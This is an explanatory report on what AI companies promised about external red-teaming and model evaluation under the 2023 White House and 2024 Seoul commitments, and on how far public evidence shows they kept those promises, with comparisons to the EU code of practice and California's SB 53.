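# External testing in the 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul AI commitments: what companies promised and what they did

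## What were the two sets of commitments, and what counts as external testing?

The White House commitments of July 2023 and the Seoul commitments of May 2024 are voluntary promises about AI safety that leading AI companies made to governments. Both cover the most powerful AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, and both give people outside the companies some part in testing them. Whether the promises obliged companies to let outsiders test their models, and whether the companies did so, depends largely on what counts as testing. An afternoon of probing by a biologist and a standardised examination by a specialist team can both be called testing, but a company that arranged the first may not have arranged anything like the second.

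### How the two sets came about

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by seven American companies. The first was to internal and external red-teaming, which means having people deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. Eight more companies signed in September 2023. Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

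The administration treated the promises as a stopgap. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the full text of the July 2023 commitments, described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that new laws, oversight and enforcement would have to follow. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. When the second group signed, the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action".

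Britain and South Korea announced the second set on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which they co-hosted. Britain had held the first summit at Bletchley Park six months earlier, and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the American commitments among the agreements the new ones built on. Sixteen companies signed. The main new duty for each was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, describing how it would assess and limit severe risks from its models. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

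Three days before that summit, the British government added four companies to the list, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. The addition is the latest update to the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Commitments | Date | Companies that signed |
|---|---|---|
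| White House | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| White House | July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul | May 2024 | Already White House signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. Others: G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |
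| Seoul | February 2025 | 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

Ten companies are on both lists, though Nvidia has been on both only since February 2025. xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, signed the Seoul commitments, but FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* found no public sign that it had ever joined the White House set. xAI's models can therefore be judged only against the Seoul commitments, while Apple's can be judged only against the White House ones.

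### No monitor and no penalty

Neither text provides for a monitor or a penalty. On the day the White House commitments were announced, O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that some of them called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen American signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and call the lack of any monitoring mechanism a key design flaw.

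The Seoul signatories promised somewhat more. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits them to set up internal accountability and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether they follow their own frameworks. But the companies themselves provide the explanation, and the text sets no penalty for missing the Paris deadline. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement in the UK government's press release, but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

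Without an official monitor, anyone checking whether a company kept its commitments has to rely largely on what the company chose to publish. Wang and colleagues point out that, apart from one commitment on public reporting, the White House signatories never promised to publish proof of what they did, so a company may have kept a promise without leaving public evidence.

### What became of the White House commitments

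In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that built on the commitments. President Trump rescinded the order when he returned to office in January 2025. As Wang and colleagues note, this did not undo the commitments, which were the companies' own and not the government's.

Whether the companies still felt bound is less clear. Between the November 2024 election and the inauguration, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories about the commitments. Inflection AI and Scale AI said they would stand by them, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce answered in general terms, and IBM also criticized "mandatory third-party audits". Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and the article contains no reply from the other seven. The commitments were supposed to last until laws covered the same issues, yet only three of the sixteen companies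 gave clear answers. The lack of a clear answer from the rest does not show that they had withdrawn.

A few months later The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had taken the commitments off its website. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

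The Trump administration has since added voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to submit models for government testing before release, and NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. Five companies had already agreed to such testing with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI): OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and later Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), which reports the signing, does not mention the 2023 commitments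 or describe the accord as replacing them.

By their own terms, the White House commitments are probably still in force. This is uncertain because the drafters of the expiry clause did not specify whose regulations would end them. Anthropic maintains a separate compliance framework for SB 53, a California law on frontier models, and a company could argue that such laws have replaced at least part of the commitments.

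### Red-teaming, evaluation, audit and bug bounty

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety conduct on the blog AI Lab Watch, distinguishes external red-teaming from external model evaluation, and this distinction matters most for judging these promises. In external red-teaming, a company shares its model with several people who know a dangerous field, such as bioengineering, and each spends about 10 hours on open-ended attempts to get dangerous behaviour out of it. In external model evaluation, the company shares the model with an outside team that specialises in drawing out what a model can do. The team runs standardised, partly automated tests that it has spent about 10,000 hours developing.

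Both figures are Stein-Perlman's rough estimates, and they do not measure the same thing. The 10 hours are one person's time with one model. The 10,000 hours are preparation, which a team can reuse on model after model, so the thousandfold gap is not a gap in the attention that any single model gets. It does help to explain why Stein-Perlman holds that red-teaming is no substitute for evaluation. A fixed set of tests gives results that one can compare between models, whereas the findings of a red-teamer depend a good deal on who the red-teamer was and what they thought to try. (That is also the strength of red-teaming: a curious expert may hit on a danger for which nobody had written a test.)

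An audit examines a company's controls, records or procedures, and the auditor may never interact with the model. According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI promised in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that independent third parties would audit its "scorecard evaluations". These auditors would check OpenAI's tests rather than run their own. Anthropic's certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, likewise covers how the company manages AI, not how any one model behaves.

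People use the word "audit" loosely, as in reports on the September 2026 accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the external auditor would assess whether a company's internal controls were working. The Straits Times reported that the auditors would assess whether AI systems were working as their designers intended. Checking internal controls is an audit in the ordinary sense, but checking AI systems could well require someone to test a model.

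A bug bounty is a standing offer of a reward to anyone who finds a flaw and reports it responsibly. The White House signatories promised bounties, contests or prizes in a separate commitment, the fourth of eight, reasoning that weaknesses may remain even after robust red-teaming. Anthropic runs its bounties through the platform HackerOne, and some of them reward people who find flaws in its classifiers, the software that screens its models' inputs and outputs. Bounty hunters usually test products already on the market, so their reports help a company fix a product but come too late to inform the decision to release it.

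One company can do all of these. In its own account of July 2026, Anthropic lists external red-teaming, bug bounties, certification and evaluations by outside bodies, including CAISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. But the company says only that it "may employ" these methods, and it does not match each one to a model and a date.

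### Depth of access

Even a skilled evaluator can learn only as much as their access allows. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous virus, and the chatbot refuses. The model may lack the knowledge to help, or it may have the knowledge but be blocked by safeguards, because the company trained it to refuse such requests and added filters that block dangerous text. A tester with access only to the finished product cannot easily tell which explanation is right. A tester can distinguish them by turning the filters off and using a version of the model without refusal training. If that version still gives no useful help, the model more likely lacks the knowledge. If it gives a working recipe, the company knows that only the safeguards stop the finished product from giving users the same help.

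AI Lab Watch's rule of thumb is that an evaluator should have somewhat deeper access than users will have, because the evaluator's failure to find anything dangerous is then stronger evidence that users will fail too. Deeper access matters even more if the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, might be stolen or the company plans to publish them, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Tests of the finished product are still useful for showing whether the safeguards hold, but they don't show what happens once someone gets past them.

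Companies have reasons to limit pre-deployment access, which lets outside testers examine a model before its public release. Such access raises the risk of leaks about release dates and capabilities, and of embarrassing demonstrations. It also takes staff time. Anthropic reported that its work with METR required "significant science and engineering support". Stein-Perlman accepts that leaks are a risk, but writes on AI Lab Watch that he does not see how it could be hard to let evaluators query an unfiltered version of the model over an ordinary connection.

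### Testing before the promises

Some external testing came before either set of commitments. In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release, according to AI Lab Watch. Neither company was obliged to arrange these tests. The White House text listed both models among those already on the market, and its red-teaming promise applied only to more powerful ones. OpenAI had argued in February 2023 that efforts like its own should "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems".

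Two of the first seven signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had given outsiders access to their models before they signed, which makes it harder to credit the promises with the testing that came later. FedScoop raised the same doubt about the White House commitments as a whole, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment separately from what they would have done anyway. A fairer test is to compare later practice with early 2023, looking at whether more companies gave outsiders early access and whether that access covered more models and went deeper than what OpenAI and Anthropic had given METR.

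## What external testing did the two texts require?

Both texts commit companies to external red-teaming, but neither clearly commits them to external model evaluation. The White House signatories promised to use outside experts in red-teaming their most powerful new models. The Seoul signatories affirmed external red-teaming in a single phrase and agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The drafters left the companies to decide how much time testers would get, what they could access and what to do about their findings.

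### The White House wording

In the heading of commitment 1 of the July 2023 White House text, the companies promise "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Further down, they commit to developing a detailed red-teaming regime that involves "drawing on independent domain experts" and covers every major public release of a new in-scope model. The promise therefore doesn't cover minor updates or models that a company uses only internally.

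In designing the regime, the companies agreed to give significant attention to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to develop or use
- cyber capabilities, such as helping someone find or exploit a software flaw
- the effects of tool use and of systems interacting, including control of physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

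This list applies to the regime as a whole, so a company could bring in biologists to test for weapons risks, leave self-replication to its own staff and still cover all five items.

Under commitment 1, companies disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. Under commitment 6, they publish a report for each significant new release within scope, including the safety evaluations they conducted and the results of adversarial testing. They may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. Neither commitment obliges a company to name its outside testers or to separate their findings from those of its staff, so a company could meet both without readers being able to tell what the outside testers had done.

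The text also doesn't define an independent expert or set a minimum time or level of access. Two biologists who each spent an afternoon with the ordinary chatbot would arguably be enough, although the companies had promised something "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed".

The companies also did not promise to act on the results. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien point out that the commitments do not explain how red-teaming will inform the decision to release a model. Senior managers might decide without seeing the findings. Ee and O'Brien also ask whether outsiders will test the version about to be released or an earlier one that the company then trains further. If the company adds new capabilities after the test, the outsiders' report will describe a different model from the one people use.

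### Did testing have to come before release?

The White House fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), commits the companies to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", with independent experts doing part of the testing. O'Brien and Miller's news report repeated the wording about independent experts, so the public learned of the promise largely in the fact sheet's terms. The fact sheet is broader than the full text because it covers the companies' "AI systems", not only the most powerful ones.

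Both sides very probably meant testing before release, although Commitment 1 does not contain the word "before". The preamble to the same document describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public" and lists external testing as part of that duty. Commitment 6 refers to adversarial testing that evaluates a model's "fitness for deployment", which makes little sense once the model is on sale. But the testing regime in Commitment 1 is "for" major public releases, and a company could claim, on a strained reading, that tests it ran the week after launch satisfy that. A critic who accuses a company of breaking the promise therefore has to rely on the preamble and the fact sheet for the timing.

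### Which models were in scope

The July 2023 text applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it names GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models that a new one would have to beat. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted this limit in its annotations to the fact sheet three days after the announcement. The version that the second group of companies signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead sets the threshold at the most advanced model produced by "the company making the commitment".

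Suppose a model's overall power could be scored, and GPT-4 scores 100. A company whose best model scores 60 releases a new one that scores 80. The July wording would not require external red-teaming of the new model, because it scores below GPT-4, but the September wording would, because it scores above the company's previous best. The change suited the second group, which included firms such as Adobe and Salesforce that might never have built a model stronger than GPT-4. The September document does not extend its wider scope to the first seven signatories.

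The September version can also be the weaker one. Suppose a company's best model scores 150 and it releases a cheaper model that scores 120. The September text does not cover the new model if "current" means at the time of its release. The July text covers it if "current" means July 2023, because the model beats everything then on the market, but not if the frontier moves as the industry advances. With a moving frontier, a company could release the second most powerful model in the world without any outside testing, which seems an odd thing for the White House to have wanted. The list of named models also suggests a fixed date, but the drafters did not settle the point.

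The September text loosened the commitment further by requiring companies to attend to the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A firm that makes only image generators could reasonably skip bioweapons. But the phrase also lets companies judge what is relevant, and outside testers are useful partly because companies can misjudge that.

### The Seoul wording

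The Seoul text, in the copy archived by AGORA, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The model that scores 80 would also be out of scope under this definition. A model that scored exactly 100 would be in scope, unlike under the July 2023 wording, which excludes ties.

The Seoul text mentions external testing in three places. The first is before the numbered paragraphs, where the companies affirm their commitment to implement a list of "current best practices", starting with internal and external red-teaming "for severe and novel threats". The list closely follows the headings of the eight White House commitments. Companies such as Mistral AI and xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments, thus made much the same promise in a shorter form that omitted the five risk areas and the independent domain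 experts.

Paragraph I requires companies to assess risks before they deploy a model. These assessments "should consider" results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". The examples of outside evaluators are independent third parties, home governments and other bodies those governments choose. A company can consider results without commissioning any evaluations. The text does not specify who decides what is appropriate, so in practice the company decides.

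Under Paragraph VIII, companies are to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing a model's risks, the adequacy of the safety framework and the company's adherence to it. The words "if at all" could be read as allowing a company to comply by publishing a statement that it uses no outside evaluators.

A company could turn away outside testers without breaching paragraph VIII. Paragraph I wouldn't be much of an obstacle either, if the company had judged external evaluation inappropriate for its models. Paragraph VII makes refusal a little harder, because it requires companies to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the earlier paragraphs. People could fairly ask the company why it thought outsiders' results were unnecessary. But paragraph VII exempts information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, and it doesn't expressly require companies to give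 reasons for every judgement.

The best-practice sentence in the Seoul text commits signatories to external red-teaming, so a company that lets no outsider test its frontier models is not meeting that commitment, whatever it publishes under paragraph VIII. External model evaluation is optional. A signatory can do without a specialist evaluator such as METR, but it must still have outsiders do some red-teaming. The transparency duty in paragraph VII covers only paragraphs I to VI, not the best-practice sentence, so it would not oblige a company to report that it had neglected the red-teaming.

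The Seoul text is much stronger than the White House text on release decisions. Companies must set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and they commit not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below them. An outsider's finding could therefore stop a release if the company took it into account and accepted that it showed a breach. The company sets the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has crossed them.

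| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Develop a red-teaming regime that draws on outside experts | Implement external red-teaming; consider external evaluations "as appropriate" |
| Timing | Before release, according to the preamble and fact sheet; commitment 1 is silent | Risk assessment before deployment; no timing for the outsiders' part |
| Tester | "Independent domain experts" | Any outside red-teamer; for evaluations, third parties, home governments or bodies they choose |
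| Access | Not specified | Not specified |
| Disclosure | Procedures, safety evaluations and results of adversarial testing | How outsiders take part, "if at all" |
| Effect on release | Not specified | No deployment if risks stay above the company's thresholds; no set weight for outsiders' findings |

### The disputed promise at Bletchley

Critics have often accused AI companies of breaking a different promise, to give UK AISI access to their models before deployment. The companies supposedly made that promise at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, between the two sets of commitments.

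In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release. Six days later Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, told MPs that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. His evidence is recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The next day the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the Commons that the summit had secured "Government-led testing pre-deployment". In the same debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), Labour's Matt Rodda asked what would happen if a company stopped co-operating.

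The summit's own document on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is far more cautious. The governments and companies it names "recognised the importance" of collaborating on testing, acknowledged that developers should rigorously assess new models before and after deployment, and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. The document gives governments a role in seeing that external evaluations take place for models "developed within their countries", which for most of the companies present would mean the American government. Britain set its new institute the goal of being ready to assess the next generation of models, but the document contains no promise by any company to give it access.

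The accompanying UK government press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, presented this as an agreed "plan". It quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both welcomed the institute but did not promise it access.

The companies may have made firmer agreements elsewhere. Sunak also welcomed their agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. Clifford mentioned agreements on model access between the companies and the body that was becoming UK AISI, under which the government's test inputs would not go into future models. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it was not possible to go into great detail. Those agreements may explicitly promise pre-deployment access, but Clifford's evidence does not establish that they do.

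In April 2024 Politico reported that the arrangement was failing. According to a summary in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, only Google DeepMind had shared its models with UK AISI before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Politico relied partly on unnamed people close to the matter, and companies rarely discuss tests of unreleased products, so its count could have missed some access. Its interviews are better evidence of what the companies thought they had agreed to. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that the company's principal relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark of Anthropic called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", which suggests he did not see it as a firm commitment.

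MPs took the officials' view. In May 2024 the committee that had questioned Clifford called on the next government to identify any developers that had refused access "in contravention of the agreement", according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Computer Weekly likewise reported that the companies had voluntarily agreed at Bletchley to give access.

The published evidence shows only that the companies endorsed a general aim of testing with governments before and after release. British ministers presented this as a firmer agreement than the summit document records. A company that then refused UK AISI access can fairly be criticised for falling short of that aim, but the document does not prove that it broke a specific promise. The Seoul text, six months later, did not contain such a promise either. Under that text, an American company's "home government" is the US government, so UK AISI qualifies only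 as an independent evaluator or as a body that the US government has chosen.

### Laws that could end the White House commitments

Under both versions of the White House text, the commitments expire once regulations cover "substantially the same issues". The Seoul text has no expiry clause. Two later sets of rules, one European and one Californian, deal with outside evaluators and could conceivably meet the White House condition.

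The European Union's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, comes much closer to requiring real external evaluation. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models with "systemic risk", which its chairs assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to testing by their own staff. A company may skip the independent testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

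The code also specifies most of what the earlier texts left open. Evaluators receive adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The drafters consider a period of at least 20 business days suitable for most risks and methods. Companies may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they must tell the EU's AI Office whether and how outside evaluators' input informed that decision. If they used no outside evaluator, they must justify not using one.

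The code is voluntary, however. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them and carry out adversarial testing, but it does not require outsiders to do this. A company that does not sign the code must still comply with the Act and may try to do so in another way.

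California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is binding but requires less. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its duties concerning outside evaluators apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework describing their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but they can comply by reporting that they used none. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes this requirement as covering the involvement of evaluators "(if any)", which is close to the Seoul wording.

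An earlier draft of the law would have required annual third-party audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted provisions on frameworks and transparency reports omit these audits. The final law does require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish or face civil penalties. A company that writes a firm promise of outside evaluation into its framework is therefore legally bound to keep it, which neither voluntary text could require.

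Neither set of rules clearly triggers the expiry clause. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, while the White House commitments also cover bias, the labelling of AI-generated images and audio, and research for social benefit. European rules cover more of these subjects, but the White House text refers to new American laws and bipartisan legislation in Congress, which suggests that its drafters had domestic regulation in mind. Even if the commitments lapse one by one as laws replace them, the promise of external red-teaming would be among the last to lapse in the United States, because SB 53 requires companies to disclose whether outsiders took part in testing but does not require them to involve outsiders.

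## Did companies honour the White House promise of external red-teaming?

Public evidence shows that four of the sixteen White House signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had outside experts red-team their models by the end of 2024. The evidence for the other twelve is thin or missing, although several said that outsiders had tested their models. The promise covered every major release, but no published evidence proves that any company kept it for all of them, or that any company broke it.

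### How the academic study scored the companies

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies against them. A company earned a point if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers read blog posts, technical reports, safety frameworks and similar material available up to 31 December 2024, and ran a search script through Perplexity, an AI search engine, to find documents they had missed. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer to let companies control their scores through what they published.

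Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. All four then settled the rest together. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the scores involved a good deal of judgement. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

Overall scores ranged from 83.3% for OpenAI to 13.3% for Apple, with an average of 53.3%, in the second version of the full preprint. Wang and colleagues give the average as 54% in the abstract of the shorter conference version. The preprint also includes a lower average of 49%, because that calculation weights the eight commitments equally, regardless of how many indicators each has.

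Three of the indicators concern red-teaming: whether a company's own staff did it, whether outsiders did it, and whether it covered all five risk areas in the White House text. The average score across the three was 35%, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned all three points. Eight companies earned the point for external red-teaming, but their evidence varied widely.

| Company | External red-teaming point | What the researchers found |
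|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Work with outside biosecurity experts; a public red-teaming challenge |
| Google | Yes | Work with a small set of independent groups; the same challenge |
| Meta | Yes | Work with outside experts; the same challenge |
| OpenAI | Yes | A standing network of outside red-teamers |
| Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI, Stability AI | Yes | The public challenge only |
| Amazon | No | No evidence, according to this entry; another entry mentions external red-teaming |
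| Apple | No | Projects with internal and external participants, but no detailed regime |
| IBM | No | An outside firm's red-teaming of its Granite model, without details |
| Inflection AI | No | A statement that it had commissioned outside experts, without details |
| Salesforce | No | Two external exercises, without enough detail to judge them |
| Adobe | No | Outside security researchers and a bug bounty |
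| Microsoft | No | A statement that it was building the capacity for external red-teaming |
| Palantir | No | Nothing |

### How a company earned the point

To earn the point, a company had to have run a "structured, organized exercise with the sole focus of external red-teaming", described what the outside team did, and distinguished that work from its own staff's. Adobe failed the first condition. It had extended its bug bounty to Firefly, its image generator, and worked with outside security researchers, but Wang and colleagues ruled that a bounty is not an external red-teaming regime. That seems right, since the White House text puts bounties under a separate commitment, for which Adobe did earn a point.

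IBM hired an outside company to red-team Granite but scored zero because it did not explain how the work was done, as the condition about description required. Cohere scored a point for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event at a hacker convention in August 2023. These two scores do not show which company's model had faced more serious outside testing, and a reader who relied on them could well be misled.

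The challenge is also weak evidence that anyone kept the promise. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned their points from it alone, and all four signed the commitments in September 2023, the month after it took place. The study scored Nvidia on Nemotron-4 340B and Stability AI on Stable Diffusion 3.5, both from 2024, so nobody at the event could have tested either model. Without these four points, only four of the sixteen companies would have passed, all of them among the first seven signatories.

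Wang and colleagues contradict themselves on Amazon. Under external red-teaming, they write that they found no relevant evidence. Under publishing the results of adversarial testing, they note that Amazon reports using "internal, and external red teaming mechanisms" but gives no results. They cite the technical report for Nova, the model family on which they scored the company. Amazon might still have deserved a zero for external red-teaming, because a passing mention does not describe what an outside team did. But the stated reason is mistaken, and Amazon belongs with IBM, Inflection AI and Salesforce, which also claimed outside testing without explaining it.

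### What the scores can and cannot prove

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. Five of the eight companies with zeros had said that outsiders helped red-team their models, so their most likely failing is poor disclosure. The commitments did not require them to describe what the outsiders did.

Some zeros may not reflect a failing, because the promise covered only in-scope models and Wang and colleagues did not check whether each company had released one. They scored Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model that was probably never in scope under the July 2023 wording. They also gave Palantir zeros for red-teaming, even though they had given it full marks by default for protecting model weights because it does not appear to develop frontier models.

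A point is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers did not require companies to show that outsiders had tested a model before its release, that they had tested every major release, or that they had enough access to find problems. A company could earn the point with one well-described exercise and then release its next three models without any outside testing.

The evidence for OpenAI is the strongest. Its report on o1, a model it released in 2024, describes external red-teaming in all five risk areas and gives results. Anthropic's perfect score looks a little generous. The researchers' stated reason for its coverage point mentions national security, weapons risks, and trust and safety, but neither self-replication nor the effects of tool use. Meta and Amazon both lost the same point for lack of evidence on those two subjects, and Google lost it over tool use alone. (Anthropic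 had published tests of whether its model could replicate itself, which may be what the researchers had in mind, but their entry does not mention them.)

### AI Lab Watch's evidence

Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch covers fewer companies than the academic study, but it looks at external model evaluation as well as red-teaming. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described the site as unfunded, unaffiliated and the work of one person. Its scorecard grades companies on what Stein-Perlman thinks they should do for safety. A separate page lists what they have committed to do, so a low grade is not a finding that a company broke a promise. Stein-Perlman later replaced the scorecard with a new one, but has not maintained the site since September 2025.

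His most relevant piece is an AI Lab Watch post from May 2024, ten months after the first companies signed. He wanted to correct a common belief that METR routinely tested the leading companies' models before release. METR seemed to have had no special access since it tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early 2023. He summed up both OpenAI's and Anthropic's use of outside evaluators before deployment at the time as "nothing". Only Google DeepMind appeared to have recently given an outside evaluator early access, which he called minimal.

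Compared with early 2023, external evaluation before release seems to have declined at two of the leading companies in the first year of the commitments. Anthropic's Claude 3 is the clearest example. According to the Center for AI Safety, it was the most powerful publicly available language model when Anthropic released it, and UK AISI had no chance to test it beforehand. Almost any reading of the White House text would cover a model that powerful. Practice has since changed. Apollo Research (2026), which itself evaluates frontier models, notes that several companies now voluntarily give outside evaluators access to models before deployment.

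Stein-Perlman also corrected the post's account of Google after Mary Phuong pointed out that it had missed the external testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The original post covered only an earlier model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google DeepMind had shared with outside groups, apparently including UK AISI. Those testers had the model with its safety training and filters in place, and they could not fine-tune it, that is, train it further to see what it can do without its safeguards. The testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro could turn the safety filters down or off, but the model still had its safety training and they still could not fine-tune it. Google published high-level results from the Gemini 1.5 Pro tests.

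The external testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro, as Google describes it, does not fit neatly under either red-teaming or evaluation. Google paid outside groups from universities, civil society and business, and gave them access for several weeks. Some worked full time and others one to three days a week. They chose their own methods. Some probed the model by hand, and others built automated tests. This is much more than the roughly 10 hours per expert that Stein-Perlman gives as typical of red-teaming. The access was shallow by his standard, but "minimal" understates the time that some of the groups spent.

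Wang and colleagues missed some of this work. They gave Google no credit for publishing results from adversarial testing, reasoning that Google described its external testing without reporting what the testers found. This is probably because they treated Gemini 1.0 as Google's flagship model, although Gemini 1.5 Pro was available well before their cut-off date.

### Weak evaluation is not a broken promise

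The lack of outside evaluators in May 2024 did not put any company in breach of the White House commitments, which required external red-teaming. Stein-Perlman's post treats the two separately and lists what each company had said about red-teaming:

- Google DeepMind said that it had done a lot of external red-teaming for Gemini.
- Anthropic said that outsiders had red-teamed for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.
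- Meta said the same, and added explosives.
- OpenAI said that it had done a lot of external red-teaming for GPT-4.
- Microsoft said only that it was "building out external red-teaming capacity".

These are the same four companies for which Wang and colleagues found more than a public challenge, and Microsoft falls short in both accounts. Both trackers relied on the companies' own statements and would have repeated any exaggeration in them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The OpenAI entry is also not evidence that the company kept its promise, because GPT-4 was released before the commitments existed. The later report on o1 is better evidence for OpenAI.

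In July 2024 Stein-Perlman assessed the first year of the commitments in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. He said that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. His main complaint about red-teaming was that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves, one of the five areas listed in the commitments. Meta replied that it did not test for self-replication specifically but did assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to it. A model that can break into a computer unaided has one of the skills it would need to copy itself there, but testing for that skill does not show whether the model has the others.

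"Technically meeting" is a fair description of most of the red-teaming evidence, because the commitment's text required so little. But it may overstate what Microsoft did, since the company's only public statement on external red-teaming was about capacity it was still building. Whether Microsoft breached the commitment depends on whether it had released an in-scope model of its own, which neither tracker establishes.

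Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that "we don't actually know the results of their red teaming" or exactly what the companies were testing for. This problem applies even to the companies with good records. The scores from Wang and colleagues largely support his claim. Only five companies earned the point for publishing results of adversarial testing, and of those five entries, only OpenAI's attributes the results to outsiders.

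### The companies' own answers

In *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, an MIT Technology Review article marking the first anniversary, Heikkila (2024) asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. Six replied, and Inflection AI did not. According to Wang and colleagues, the article found evidence of progress on technical measures, including red-teaming and watermarking, and on investment in safety research. They report that it found less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws and reporting to the public.

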